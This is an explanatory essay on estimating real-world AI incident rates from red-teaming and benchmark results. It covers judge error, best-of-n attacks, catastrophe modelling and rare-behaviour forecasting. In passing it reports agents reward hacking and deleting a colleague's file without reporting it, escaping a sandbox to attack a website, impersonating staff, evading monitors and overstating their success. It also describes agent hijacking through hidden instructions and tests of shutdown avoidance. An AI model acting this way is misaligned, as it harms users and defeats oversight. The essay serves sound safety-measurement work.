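# Turning adversarial evaluation results into estimates of real-world AI incident frequency

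## From attacks in a test to incidents in the world

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which people try to make an AI system misbehave, or put it in situations where misbehaving would benefit it, and count how often it misbehaves. Developers, regulators and insurers would like to use these counts to estimate how often the system will cause harm once the public is using it. The two quantities are related, but estimating one from the other requires several other numbers, few of which can be obtained from the test.

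A result from December 2026 shows the difficulty. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security start-up Gray Swan, includes a benchmark for reward hacking. Here, reward hacking means that an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) cheats to complete an ordinary job. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest score, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the testers repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a build cache (a store of files that programmers' tools reuse) deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another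 team still needed, and finished without reporting it.

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.8%, but a company that gives it a thousand jobs should expect eight cheats only if those jobs resemble the 25 scenarios in roughly equal proportions. A model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If half of a company's work resembled that one scenario, the model would cheat on 10% of the company's jobs. If none of the work did, the test would give no reason to expect any cheating. The ranking of models probably carries over to real work better than the rates do, and the rates are uncertain even within the test. For example, Faisal reports 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

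The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem an "evaluation gap" and concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. This conclusion leaves open how wide the gap is for a given evaluation result and whether other information could close it.

### Attacks, incidents and exposure

Many of the published numbers come from red teaming, which Bengio and colleagues define as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. With AI models, this often means looking for inputs that trigger bad behaviour. Red teams can be small groups of specialists or crowds. NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes competitions in which participants develop new attacks against models and their defences. One such attack is agent hijacking, where the attacker hides instructions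 in an email, web page or code repository that an agent will later read. The usual summary of a red-teaming exercise is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in the test that human or automated judges deemed to have produced the unwanted behaviour.

Gray Swan held a competition of this kind from 16 to 27 November 2026. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) broke a model's safeguards. The success rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across models. These rates count each user message as an attempt, so they are not directly comparable with rates from a test that counts whole conversations.

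Only 1,179 participants ever managed a break, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If every message had the same independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded dozens of times. Part of the explanation may be that many people sent a handful of messages and left. I can't say what explains the rest, but differences in skill are an obvious candidate. Whatever the explanation, 2.8% is the success rate for that group of people, working for prizes over those twelve days.

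An incident is an event in real use in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm or nearly does. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents taking part in an outside company's evaluation probed the research group's site and impersonated staff, without reaching any private data. Faisal recounts a similar but worse case from July, in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Real use" therefore has to include test runs that reach live systems, and a count that covers only paying customers will miss some of the more serious cases.

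Exposure is the amount of use, or the value of property, that an incident could affect. The natural unit might be a session for a chatbot or a task for a coding agent. The incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, such as three per million sessions.

### The incident-rate equation

The chain from use to harm fits on one line:

incident rate = exposure × attempt rate × success given an attempt × harm given success

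The attempt rate is how often real people try a given attack, per unit of exposure. Success given an attempt is the probability that the attack produces the unwanted behaviour, and harm given success is the probability that this behaviour then causes or nearly causes harm. Multiplying these three quantities by exposure gives the expected number of incidents, either per million sessions if exposure is set to a million sessions, or per year if it is set to a year's sessions. If several kinds of attack matter, the total is the sum of the estimates for each kind.

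Red teaming helps estimate the third term, but it measures the testers' success, and real attackers may do better or worse. The ratio between the two is the transfer factor. The estimate also depends on whether the judges scored the attacks correctly.

Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and nobody tries it more than once in a session. If 10 sessions in a million contain the attack, attackers succeed an average of 0.5 times per million sessions. If 10,000 in a million contain it, they succeed 500 times. The number of successes differs by a factor of a thousand, even though the model and its test score are the same. In Gray Swan's November competition, the easiest model to break had a success rate 38 times that of the hardest. A buyer should care about that difference, but the uncertainty from not knowing the attempt rate can easily be larger.

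Multiplying by the probability that a successful attack causes harm lowers both estimates. If that probability is one in ten, 500 successes per million sessions become 50 incidents, and 0.5 successes become 0.05 incidents. A service with 100 million sessions a year would then have 5,000 incidents a year under the first estimate and five under the second.

Evidence on that last factor is limited. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model graded 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The 3.4% isn't a reliable value for the equation, because people post about an agent when it has annoyed or alarmed them, so harmless misbehaviour is probably rarer in the collection than in real use, and nobody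 has verified the reports. The collection also doesn't include a measure of total use, which is needed to calculate a rate.

One more factor separates incidents from the incidents that anyone writes down:

recorded incidents = incidents × probability of detection

At a detection probability of 20%, only 10 of the example's 50 incidents per million sessions are recorded. A company that doubles its monitoring may see its recorded incidents double even though its product is as safe as before. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluator METR, no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied". But much use is not monitored, and an agent that had erased its traces well would be unlikely to appear in such a collection. Also, 18 of the cases come from capability evaluations, so they are better evidence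 of what agents do under test than of how often incidents occur in use.

### Failures without an attacker

Nobody attacked the agent that deleted the other team's file, so an attempt rate has no meaning for failures of this kind. The estimate instead uses how often agents encounter situations that provoke the failure, and it replaces the probability that an attempt succeeds with the probability that an agent fails in such a situation. For the build cache, the missing number is how often agents run short of space in storage they share with someone else.

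Experiments suggest that an agent's situation can greatly affect how often it fails. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) linked AI agents in networks of 256 and found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. At those rates, about 2.4% of agents would cheat in a network where 1% have a cheating neighbour, and 23% would cheat where half do. Each agent that cheats also exposes its neighbours to the situation that provokes cheating, so a small initial rate can grow. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection, as 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

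Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions of them. A customer who chooses an agent for its score and then gives it problems the staff couldn't solve may therefore see more cheating than the score suggests. Differences in difficulty also make results from different tests hard to compare. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 at 14.1% on a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-6.2 Astra's figure is 0.8%. We can't tell from the two numbers alone how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the exercises.

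Measurements from real use vary as well. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) applied automated judges to 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In SWE-chat, a public collection, the judges found severe monitor evasion, where the agent weakens review or monitoring without permission, in 1.9% of sessions, and severe overselling of its own success in 1.8%. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation behind the study, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The rates from either collection would have been a poor estimate of the rates in the other. The users, projects and mix of models all differed, and Zhang cautions against comparing models on this data.

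These are also rates of behaviour rather than incidents. Zhang counts a session as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had significant consequences, but a flagrant lie that the user spots at once may harm nobody. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* similarly distinguishes cheating in deployment, which may cause harm, from cheating in a capability test, which may make the model look able to do something it can't.

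### An older answer: catastrophe models

Insurers have a direct interest in the left-hand side of the equation, because premiums have to cover expected losses. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies a lack of data on the frequency and severity of losses, and its other proposals depend on filling that gap. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose that insurers partly make up for the missing data by using evaluation scores in their pricing as "quasi-actuarial data". Insurers would then be pricing from the success term while the attempt rate remains uncertain. This could still work for telling safer customers from riskier ones, which is a good part of an underwriter's job, but setting the overall level of premiums is harder.

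Insurers have faced a shortage of loss data before, because disasters are too rare for any company to rely on its own claims as a guide. They responded by developing catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and estimate the probability of losses of each size. A catastrophe model has four parts. The event set lists the simulated disasters, each with an annual rate. The exposure data describe the location, construction and value of the buildings at risk. Vulnerability functions give the expected damage to each type of building at each level of wind, blast or other force. Financial terms, such as deductibles and policy limits, convert the damage into the insurer's loss.

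An attack success rate corresponds most closely to a point on a vulnerability function. It measures how often attacks succeed once attempted, much as a laboratory test of a roof measures how well it withstands a given wind. The frequency of attacks, like the annual rate of storms, has to be estimated from other data.

The two most important outputs are average annual loss, which is the mean loss across all simulated years, and exceedance probability, which is the probability that a year's losses reach a given amount. Suppose an event set contains just two storms, one that costs $10 billion and strikes on average once in a hundred years, and one that costs $500 million and strikes once in ten. The average annual loss is $100 million plus $50 million, or $150 million. The probability of losing $5 billion or more in a year is about 1%, and an insurer that had set aside only the average annual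 loss would not survive such a year.

An incident rate is an average, so it can hide whether incidents are spread out or clustered. Fifty incidents per million sessions pose a different risk if they all happen in one afternoon than if they are scattered through the year. Trout and colleagues report that three providers of underlying models account for over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could affect many policyholders at once. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many losses from one event or shared cause.

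Hurricanes and terrorism are the two instructive cases because only terrorists choose their targets. Strengthening one house does not send a hurricane to the neighbours, so modellers can estimate the frequency of storms separately from the strength of buildings and multiply. They also have a long record of storms to work from.

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* explains that insurers ordinarily estimate risk from past damage in similar events, and that US policymakers recognised in the early 2000s that this method did not work for terrorism. Terrorists choose their targets and watch the defences, so the rate of attack on a building depends in part on how well its owners have protected it and its neighbours. The attempt rate and the success probability are therefore not independent. The same is true of deliberate attacks on AI systems. When a developer blocks one attack,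 its success rate may fall and fewer people may try it, while attempts at some other attack go up. Multiplying last month's success rate by last month's attempt rate would then overstate the danger from the blocked attack and miss the increase in the other.

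## What an attack success rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many attack success rates can't support the conclusions people draw from them. Red teams routinely publish these rates, which makes the probability that an attempt succeeds look like the easiest term in the incident-rate equation to fill in. The paper focuses on jailbreaking, or getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Researchers often call one model safer than another, or one attack stronger than another, based on two success rates that don't measure the same thing.

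Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. A doctor would use these figures to estimate the survival rates that the wider population would have under each treatment. Statisticians call the quantity that a study is meant to estimate an estimand. Enrolling more patients wouldn't fix a comparison between three-year survival on one drug and two-year survival on another, because the estimands differ.

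An attack success rate is also an estimate, but it is often unclear what it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues say that testers have to settle this with a probabilistic threat model with three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as unwanted behaviour. The goal distribution lists what attackers want from the model and how common each aim is. The conditions cover the attackers' resources, knowledge and constraints, such as whether they can practise on the target. Until testers specify all three, a success rate of 5% describes only what happened in one test.

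Comparing two attack success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, unlike one group's two-year survival and another's three-year survival. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. A confidence interval guarantees neither, since it accounts only for chance variation in which cases the testers sampled.

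Predicting incidents also means comparing what happened in the test with what will happen in use, so the same requirements apply. The goals in the test need to match the mix of goals real attackers have, or differ from it in a known way. The testers need the skill, access and persistence of real attackers, and need to face the same system. The judge has to apply the standard of success that matters outside the test, and its errors have to be negligible or of known size. Failing any of these requirements can change the estimate tenfold or more.

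### One try or fifty

An attack success rate can be the share of attacks that succeed, as in Gray Swan's per-message rates. In jailbreaking research it is more often the share of goals achieved, and researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one response per goal, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. This comes close to counting a goal as achieved if any of the 392 responses succeeded.

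If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per try becomes 39.5% over 50 tries and 98.1% over 392. The average chance per try isn't enough to work out the best-of-50 figure, however, because it also matters how success is spread across goals:

| Three ways to average 1% per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
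|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| Half the goals have a 2% chance, half have none | 1% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 50.0% |
| One goal in a hundred always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If most real users give up after one refusal, an analyst needs the single-try success rate, which can't be calculated from a best-of-50 rate alone. A published best-of-50 rate of 31.8% is consistent with a single-try rate of 0.76% if all goals are equally vulnerable, and with a rate about forty times higher, 31.8%, if some goals always succeed and the others never do.

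Chouldechova and colleagues showed the effect on two sizes of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. For each of 100 harmful prompts, they drew 49 responses under each of 49 settings that control how random the model's answers are. The single-response success rate stayed at about 20% except under the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it for others from almost zero to slightly higher. These changes roughly cancel in an average, but over 49 tries the small increases make at least one success much more likely for prompts that started near zero.

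They then sent the smaller model 160 prompts from another study, 50 times each and with no attack added. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. The original study reported a success rate of 31% for a single response to the plain prompts and 88% for the best of its 17 attack methods. Most of the other methods were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the attacks' apparent strength may have come from the number of tries.

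A developer can remove this ambiguity by publishing results for several numbers of tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, does this for attacks that unfold over a conversation, and counts the model as passing at n attempts only if it resists all n. But OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests without the safeguards used in production, such as separate classifiers that screen for harmful content. If those safeguards stopped nine in ten harmful answers, a 5% success rate would fall to 0.5%. This assumes, without any particular reason, that attacks which get past the model are no better than others at getting past the classifiers.

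### What the judge counts

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the true standard of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a policy, from the judge that scores the test, which is often another language model. Sometimes a response that fully complies with a prompt would still not meet the true standard. One study's 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of its ten prompts about political activities, only one would have led to a clear breach of OpenAI's policy if a model had complied, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The study still presented success rates of over 80% in this category as evidence that attacks were defeating the policy.

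Experts may also disagree about the standard. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with a scoring rule) for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who worked on mental health, had found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

Where the standard is clear, the judge still makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. On average, a test will then report:

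measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When the behaviour is rare, nearly all responses are harmless, and the judge's false alarms can outnumber the violations it correctly flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case for the image-sharing platform Pinterest. To put the case in terms of 100,000 responses, suppose 100 are real violations and the judge recognises 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, that adds about 100 false alarms. The judge then flags about 190 responses, nearly twice the true number of violations, even though it classifies about 99.9% of responses correctly.

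Many judges are much worse than that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If a judge of attacks counted 30% of failed attacks as successes and missed 10% of successful ones, a true success rate of 1% would be measured as 30.6%. The judge would overstate any true rate below 75% and understate any above it.

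Anyone who knows both error rates can correct the bias, since the true rate is α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the error rates from a small set of human-labelled responses, but a small set is not enough when the behaviour is rare. In the Pinterest example, checking even 10,000 harmless responses would turn up only about ten false positives, which is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected estimate of the true rate would then lie somewhere between 0.01% and 0.16%. A separate problem is that a small test may contain no rare failures at all.

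Judge errors distort the success rate more when an attack is allowed many tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses, if its errors are independent. A model that never misbehaved could therefore have a measured best-of-50 success rate of 39.5%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that something like this happens in practice. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and the researchers compared the labels with the verdicts of four other judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. Polling several judges did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which relied on heavy sampling,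 had the lowest rate once the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

The coin-flip result probably makes judges look worse than they are over a whole test, because the sample included only responses that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. Nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so this correction can lower a success rate but never raise it. The human labellers scored willingness to comply, so they counted instructions as harmful even if those instructions would never work.

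### Prompts chosen because they are hard

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on both difficult prompts and ordinary use. On a set of challenging prompts about harassment, 17.8% of the model's outputs were unsafe. OpenAI also took recent user conversations, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and estimated that 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first figure is about 300 times the second. The units differ, and OpenAI calls the second method experimental, but a large gap is unsurprising because the company built the challenging set around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that error rates on that set don't represent average traffic.

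As with Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, the failure rate in real use, or field rate, depends on how common each type of prompt is. Suppose a model fails on 20% of hard prompts and 0.01% of all others. The field rate is 0.03% if one in a thousand real requests is a hard prompt, and 0.21% if one in a hundred is. A test of only hard prompts gives 20% in both cases.

Deliberately choosing hard cases doesn't bias an estimate if each case's probability of selection is recorded and corrected for. Pinterest's daily samples favour items that a risk model has scored as suspicious, which raises the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The system then divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection, so an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts for a tenth as much. Dobi and colleagues explain that this removes the selection bias because every item that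 users saw that day had a known chance of entering the sample.

Nobody knows how likely a given real request was to end up in a red team's test set, and requests that nobody on the team thought of had no chance of being included. Failure rates on difficult prompts might still help predict failure rates in use if the two rose and fell together, but checking that requires production data.

### From outputs to harm

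Even a perfectly measured attack success rate would be a rate of model outputs, not of real-world incidents. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had specified in advance. Pass/fail rates were the main or only measure in 79%. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for those levels. In 68%, the model answered only a single message. The counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues advise reading them as trends rather than precise measurements.

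The review describes a chain of proxies in which designers turn an abstract idea of safety into scenarios or prompts, a model responds to them, and a judge scores the responses. Halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, because nobody has established how the scores relate to harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by how common the relevant kind of request is in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 80.6% of test prompts involving sexual content and 84.8% of those involving violence or extremism. In WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content had a prevalence of 5.93%, and violence or extremism 0.79%. The estimated frequency of unsafe responses is therefore about ten times higher for sexual content (1.15% of queries) than for violence or extremism (0.12%), although the refusal rates are similar.

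This improves the estimate by including the missing attempt rate, but it assumes that the model fails as often on ordinary requests in each category as on the test prompts. OpenAI's harassment figures suggest that this assumption can be very wrong. They also count against another proposal in the review, to treat benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in deployment and add a safety margin. The failure rate on prompts chosen for difficulty can be far above the rate in deployment. A benchmark of routine prompts can also miss the worst failures altogether.

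The review also estimates an expected legal liability of around $10,000 a year. It multiplies GPT-4 Turbo's 0.6% failure rate on attacks that seek copyrighted material by the share of queries that are such attacks (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical award of $31,591. The 1% is the share of queries that follow any jailbreak pattern, because no figure existed for copyright alone, and the 0.2% is a ratio of lawsuits to takedown notices. Yu and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration, and most of its uncertainty comes from inputs other than the benchmark score. The range of awards that the review considers, from $345 to $2.9 million, could alone change the result by a factor of more than 8,000.

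### Finding faults and comparing versions

Many red teams would reply that they were not trying to measure frequency. One successful attack proves that a fault exists, and a developer can fix it without knowing how often anyone will exploit it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt such "existence proof" work from their criticism.

Comparing two versions of a model under one fixed protocol is also easier than predicting incidents. Both versions face the same prompts, so the mix of prompts can't by itself create a difference between two identical models. If the judge also has the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) on both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a real improvement of ten percentage points would be measured as an improvement of six.

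A judge can err differently on different models, though. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes on one model and raises more false alarms on the other. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. An attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% according to a language-model judge.

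*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports experiments in which significance tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences between systems that did not differ. Tests that corrected for judge bias kept such errors at the intended level. Scoring mistakes can also look like changes in the model. OpenAI's safety score for hateful content fell from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 to 0.868 for GPT-5.5, and the company traced the low score to translation requests that did not violate any policy.

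The selection of test prompts can also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, but their failures are unrelated. On a test set built from the older model's failures, the older model would fail every time and the newer one about 10% of the time, although neither is safer overall. The GPT-6 Astra card says OpenAI expected its older models to refuse less often on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models. The card also advises against comparing its scores with those in previous cards, since policies, graders and datasets change.

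Li and colleagues interviewed five developers, who said the intended uses of safety benchmarks include tracking progress and comparing models. Those in industry said they relied on red teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks for their own safety evaluations. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is, but logs and feedback at least come from real use.

If a company estimates its new model's incidents by scaling the old model's count by the change in the success rate, even a small false positive rate distorts the estimate. If the judge detects every real success but wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a true fall from 2% to 1% appears as a fall from about 3% to 2%. The company would then expect incidents to fall by a third when it should expect them to fall by half. With a perfect judge, the scaling would still assume that the new model resists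 the attacks people actually use as well as it resists those in the test.

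## Extrapolating from small tests to millions of queries

Developers usually fix the faults that a test uncovers, so many models eventually pass a test without a single failure. A model with an attack success rate of zero in testing can still fail many times in use. If a model fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with zero failures in n trials, at the usual 95% confidence, is the p that makes this probability 5%. For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p)^n is close to −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

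After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures per million queries. Lowering that upper limit to one per million would take 3 million trials without a failure. Estimating a low rate takes even more trials than bounding it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate, takes about 10 million runs.

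The rule of three gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a textbook Bayesian method that gives a forecast, but the method requires a starting assumption about which failure rates are likely. If every rate from 0 to 100% is assumed equally likely before testing, an AI model that has passed 1,000 tasks has about a 50% chance of passing the next 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of passing the next million. A developer with good reason to expect a rate below one in a million would get a much more favorable forecast from the same test.

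Both calculations assume independent trials. Running 100 prompts ten times each gives 1,000 trials, but if only certain prompts cause failures, the test is closer to one of 100 trials, and up to 3% of prompts could cause failures. Failures do cluster this way. Kim and colleagues gave models maths word problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, occurred when one of the numbers was 2/7.

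### Near misses

Passing a test doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. A model may refuse two queries in a test even though it would comply with one of them once in 100 answers and with the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of this information by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the query. If the unwanted behaviour is one exact sentence, they can calculate the probability directly, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next.

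From these probabilities, Jones and colleagues forecast three properties of a deployment with n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

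Aggregate risk can be substantial even if each query poses very little risk. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in ten million, the probability of at least one elicitation is 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or 9.5%. With ten million such queries, it is 63%.

The expected number of failures, which is the sum of the elicitation probabilities, is more useful for estimating an incident rate than the aggregate risk. That sum is 0.1 for the million queries and 1 for the ten million. It is close to the aggregate risk only while both are small, and it keeps growing after the aggregate risk levels off near 100%.

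### Extending a line through the ten riskiest queries

A deployment of a million queries will probably include some that are riskier than anything in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how much riskier by extrapolating from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They first convert each probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A line fitted to raw probabilities would soon pass 100%. The score has no upper limit and rises with p, from −2.63 at one in a million to 0.37 at one half.

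In a test of 1,000 queries, roughly one future query in 1,000 should score as high as the highest test query, and roughly one in 100 as high as the tenth highest. The method takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

ln(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Setting the share to 1/n and solving for the score gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n should exceed. Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast of worst-query risk.

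Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share is nearly linear in the upper tail. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with the scaling laws that describe how models improve with more training, but they don't prove that elicitation scores must behave this way.

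Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. Fitting the line to only these two points keeps the arithmetic short and gives a = −5.68 for the slope and b = −19.5.

| Number of queries (n) | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | −2.63 | Test |
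| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | −1.81 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | −1.41 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | −1.00 | Forecast |

The same table gives a predicted behaviour frequency of one query in 100,000 for elicitation probabilities above 1 in 60. In a million queries, the 10,000 riskiest would together produce about 1.2 failures on average, and the worst query would contribute only 0.07 of that. Most of the expected failures come from queries ranked roughly between 10th and 1,000th, so forecasting the single worst query's risk is not enough to estimate the failure rate.

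The extrapolation can depend heavily on one query. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst of a million queries would drop from 1 in 15 to about 1 in 780. Fitting ten points reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues still list sensitivity to the particular test set as a limitation.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues published their forecasting method in February 2025. They tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each (the version before training as an assistant), all of which are now several generations old. For each of 19 topics in dangerous chemistry and biology, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers divided these queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared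 each forecast with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment.

The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test. Typical queries largely determine the curve's shape, although the forecast is about extreme ones. In the table, an average log error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
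|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The straight line was clearly better than the log-normal, especially for behaviour frequency, where the log-normal forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of several thousand. The line's own accuracy was mixed. Its average log error for worst-query risk was 1.7, a factor of about 50, yet 72% of those forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method doesn't provide a margin of error to help users identify the bad forecasts in advance. Jones and colleagues name uncertainty estimates as future work.

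As test sets grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the average log error for worst-query risk fell by about 0.7, while the log-normal forecasts barely improved. Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, highlights the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 in its summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*. Of those forecasts, 86% came within a factor of ten.

In these experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one exact sentence, or one key word within it. Because a model can express the same harmful information in many other ways, the researchers ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting those that contained a key term. Extrapolation had an average log error of 0.17 for worst-query risk, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. However, the deployments in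 this check had at most 10,000 queries, and the elicitation probabilities were much higher than in the main experiments, which leaves less room for large errors on a log scale.

The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model for its product, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal. Answers to multiple-choice questions may, however, be a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools.

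### Measuring small probabilities with fewer answers

The rule of three also applies to a single query. If a model answers it 10,000 times without a failure, the elicitation probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. Sampling that many answers to every test query takes a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly relied on exact sentences.

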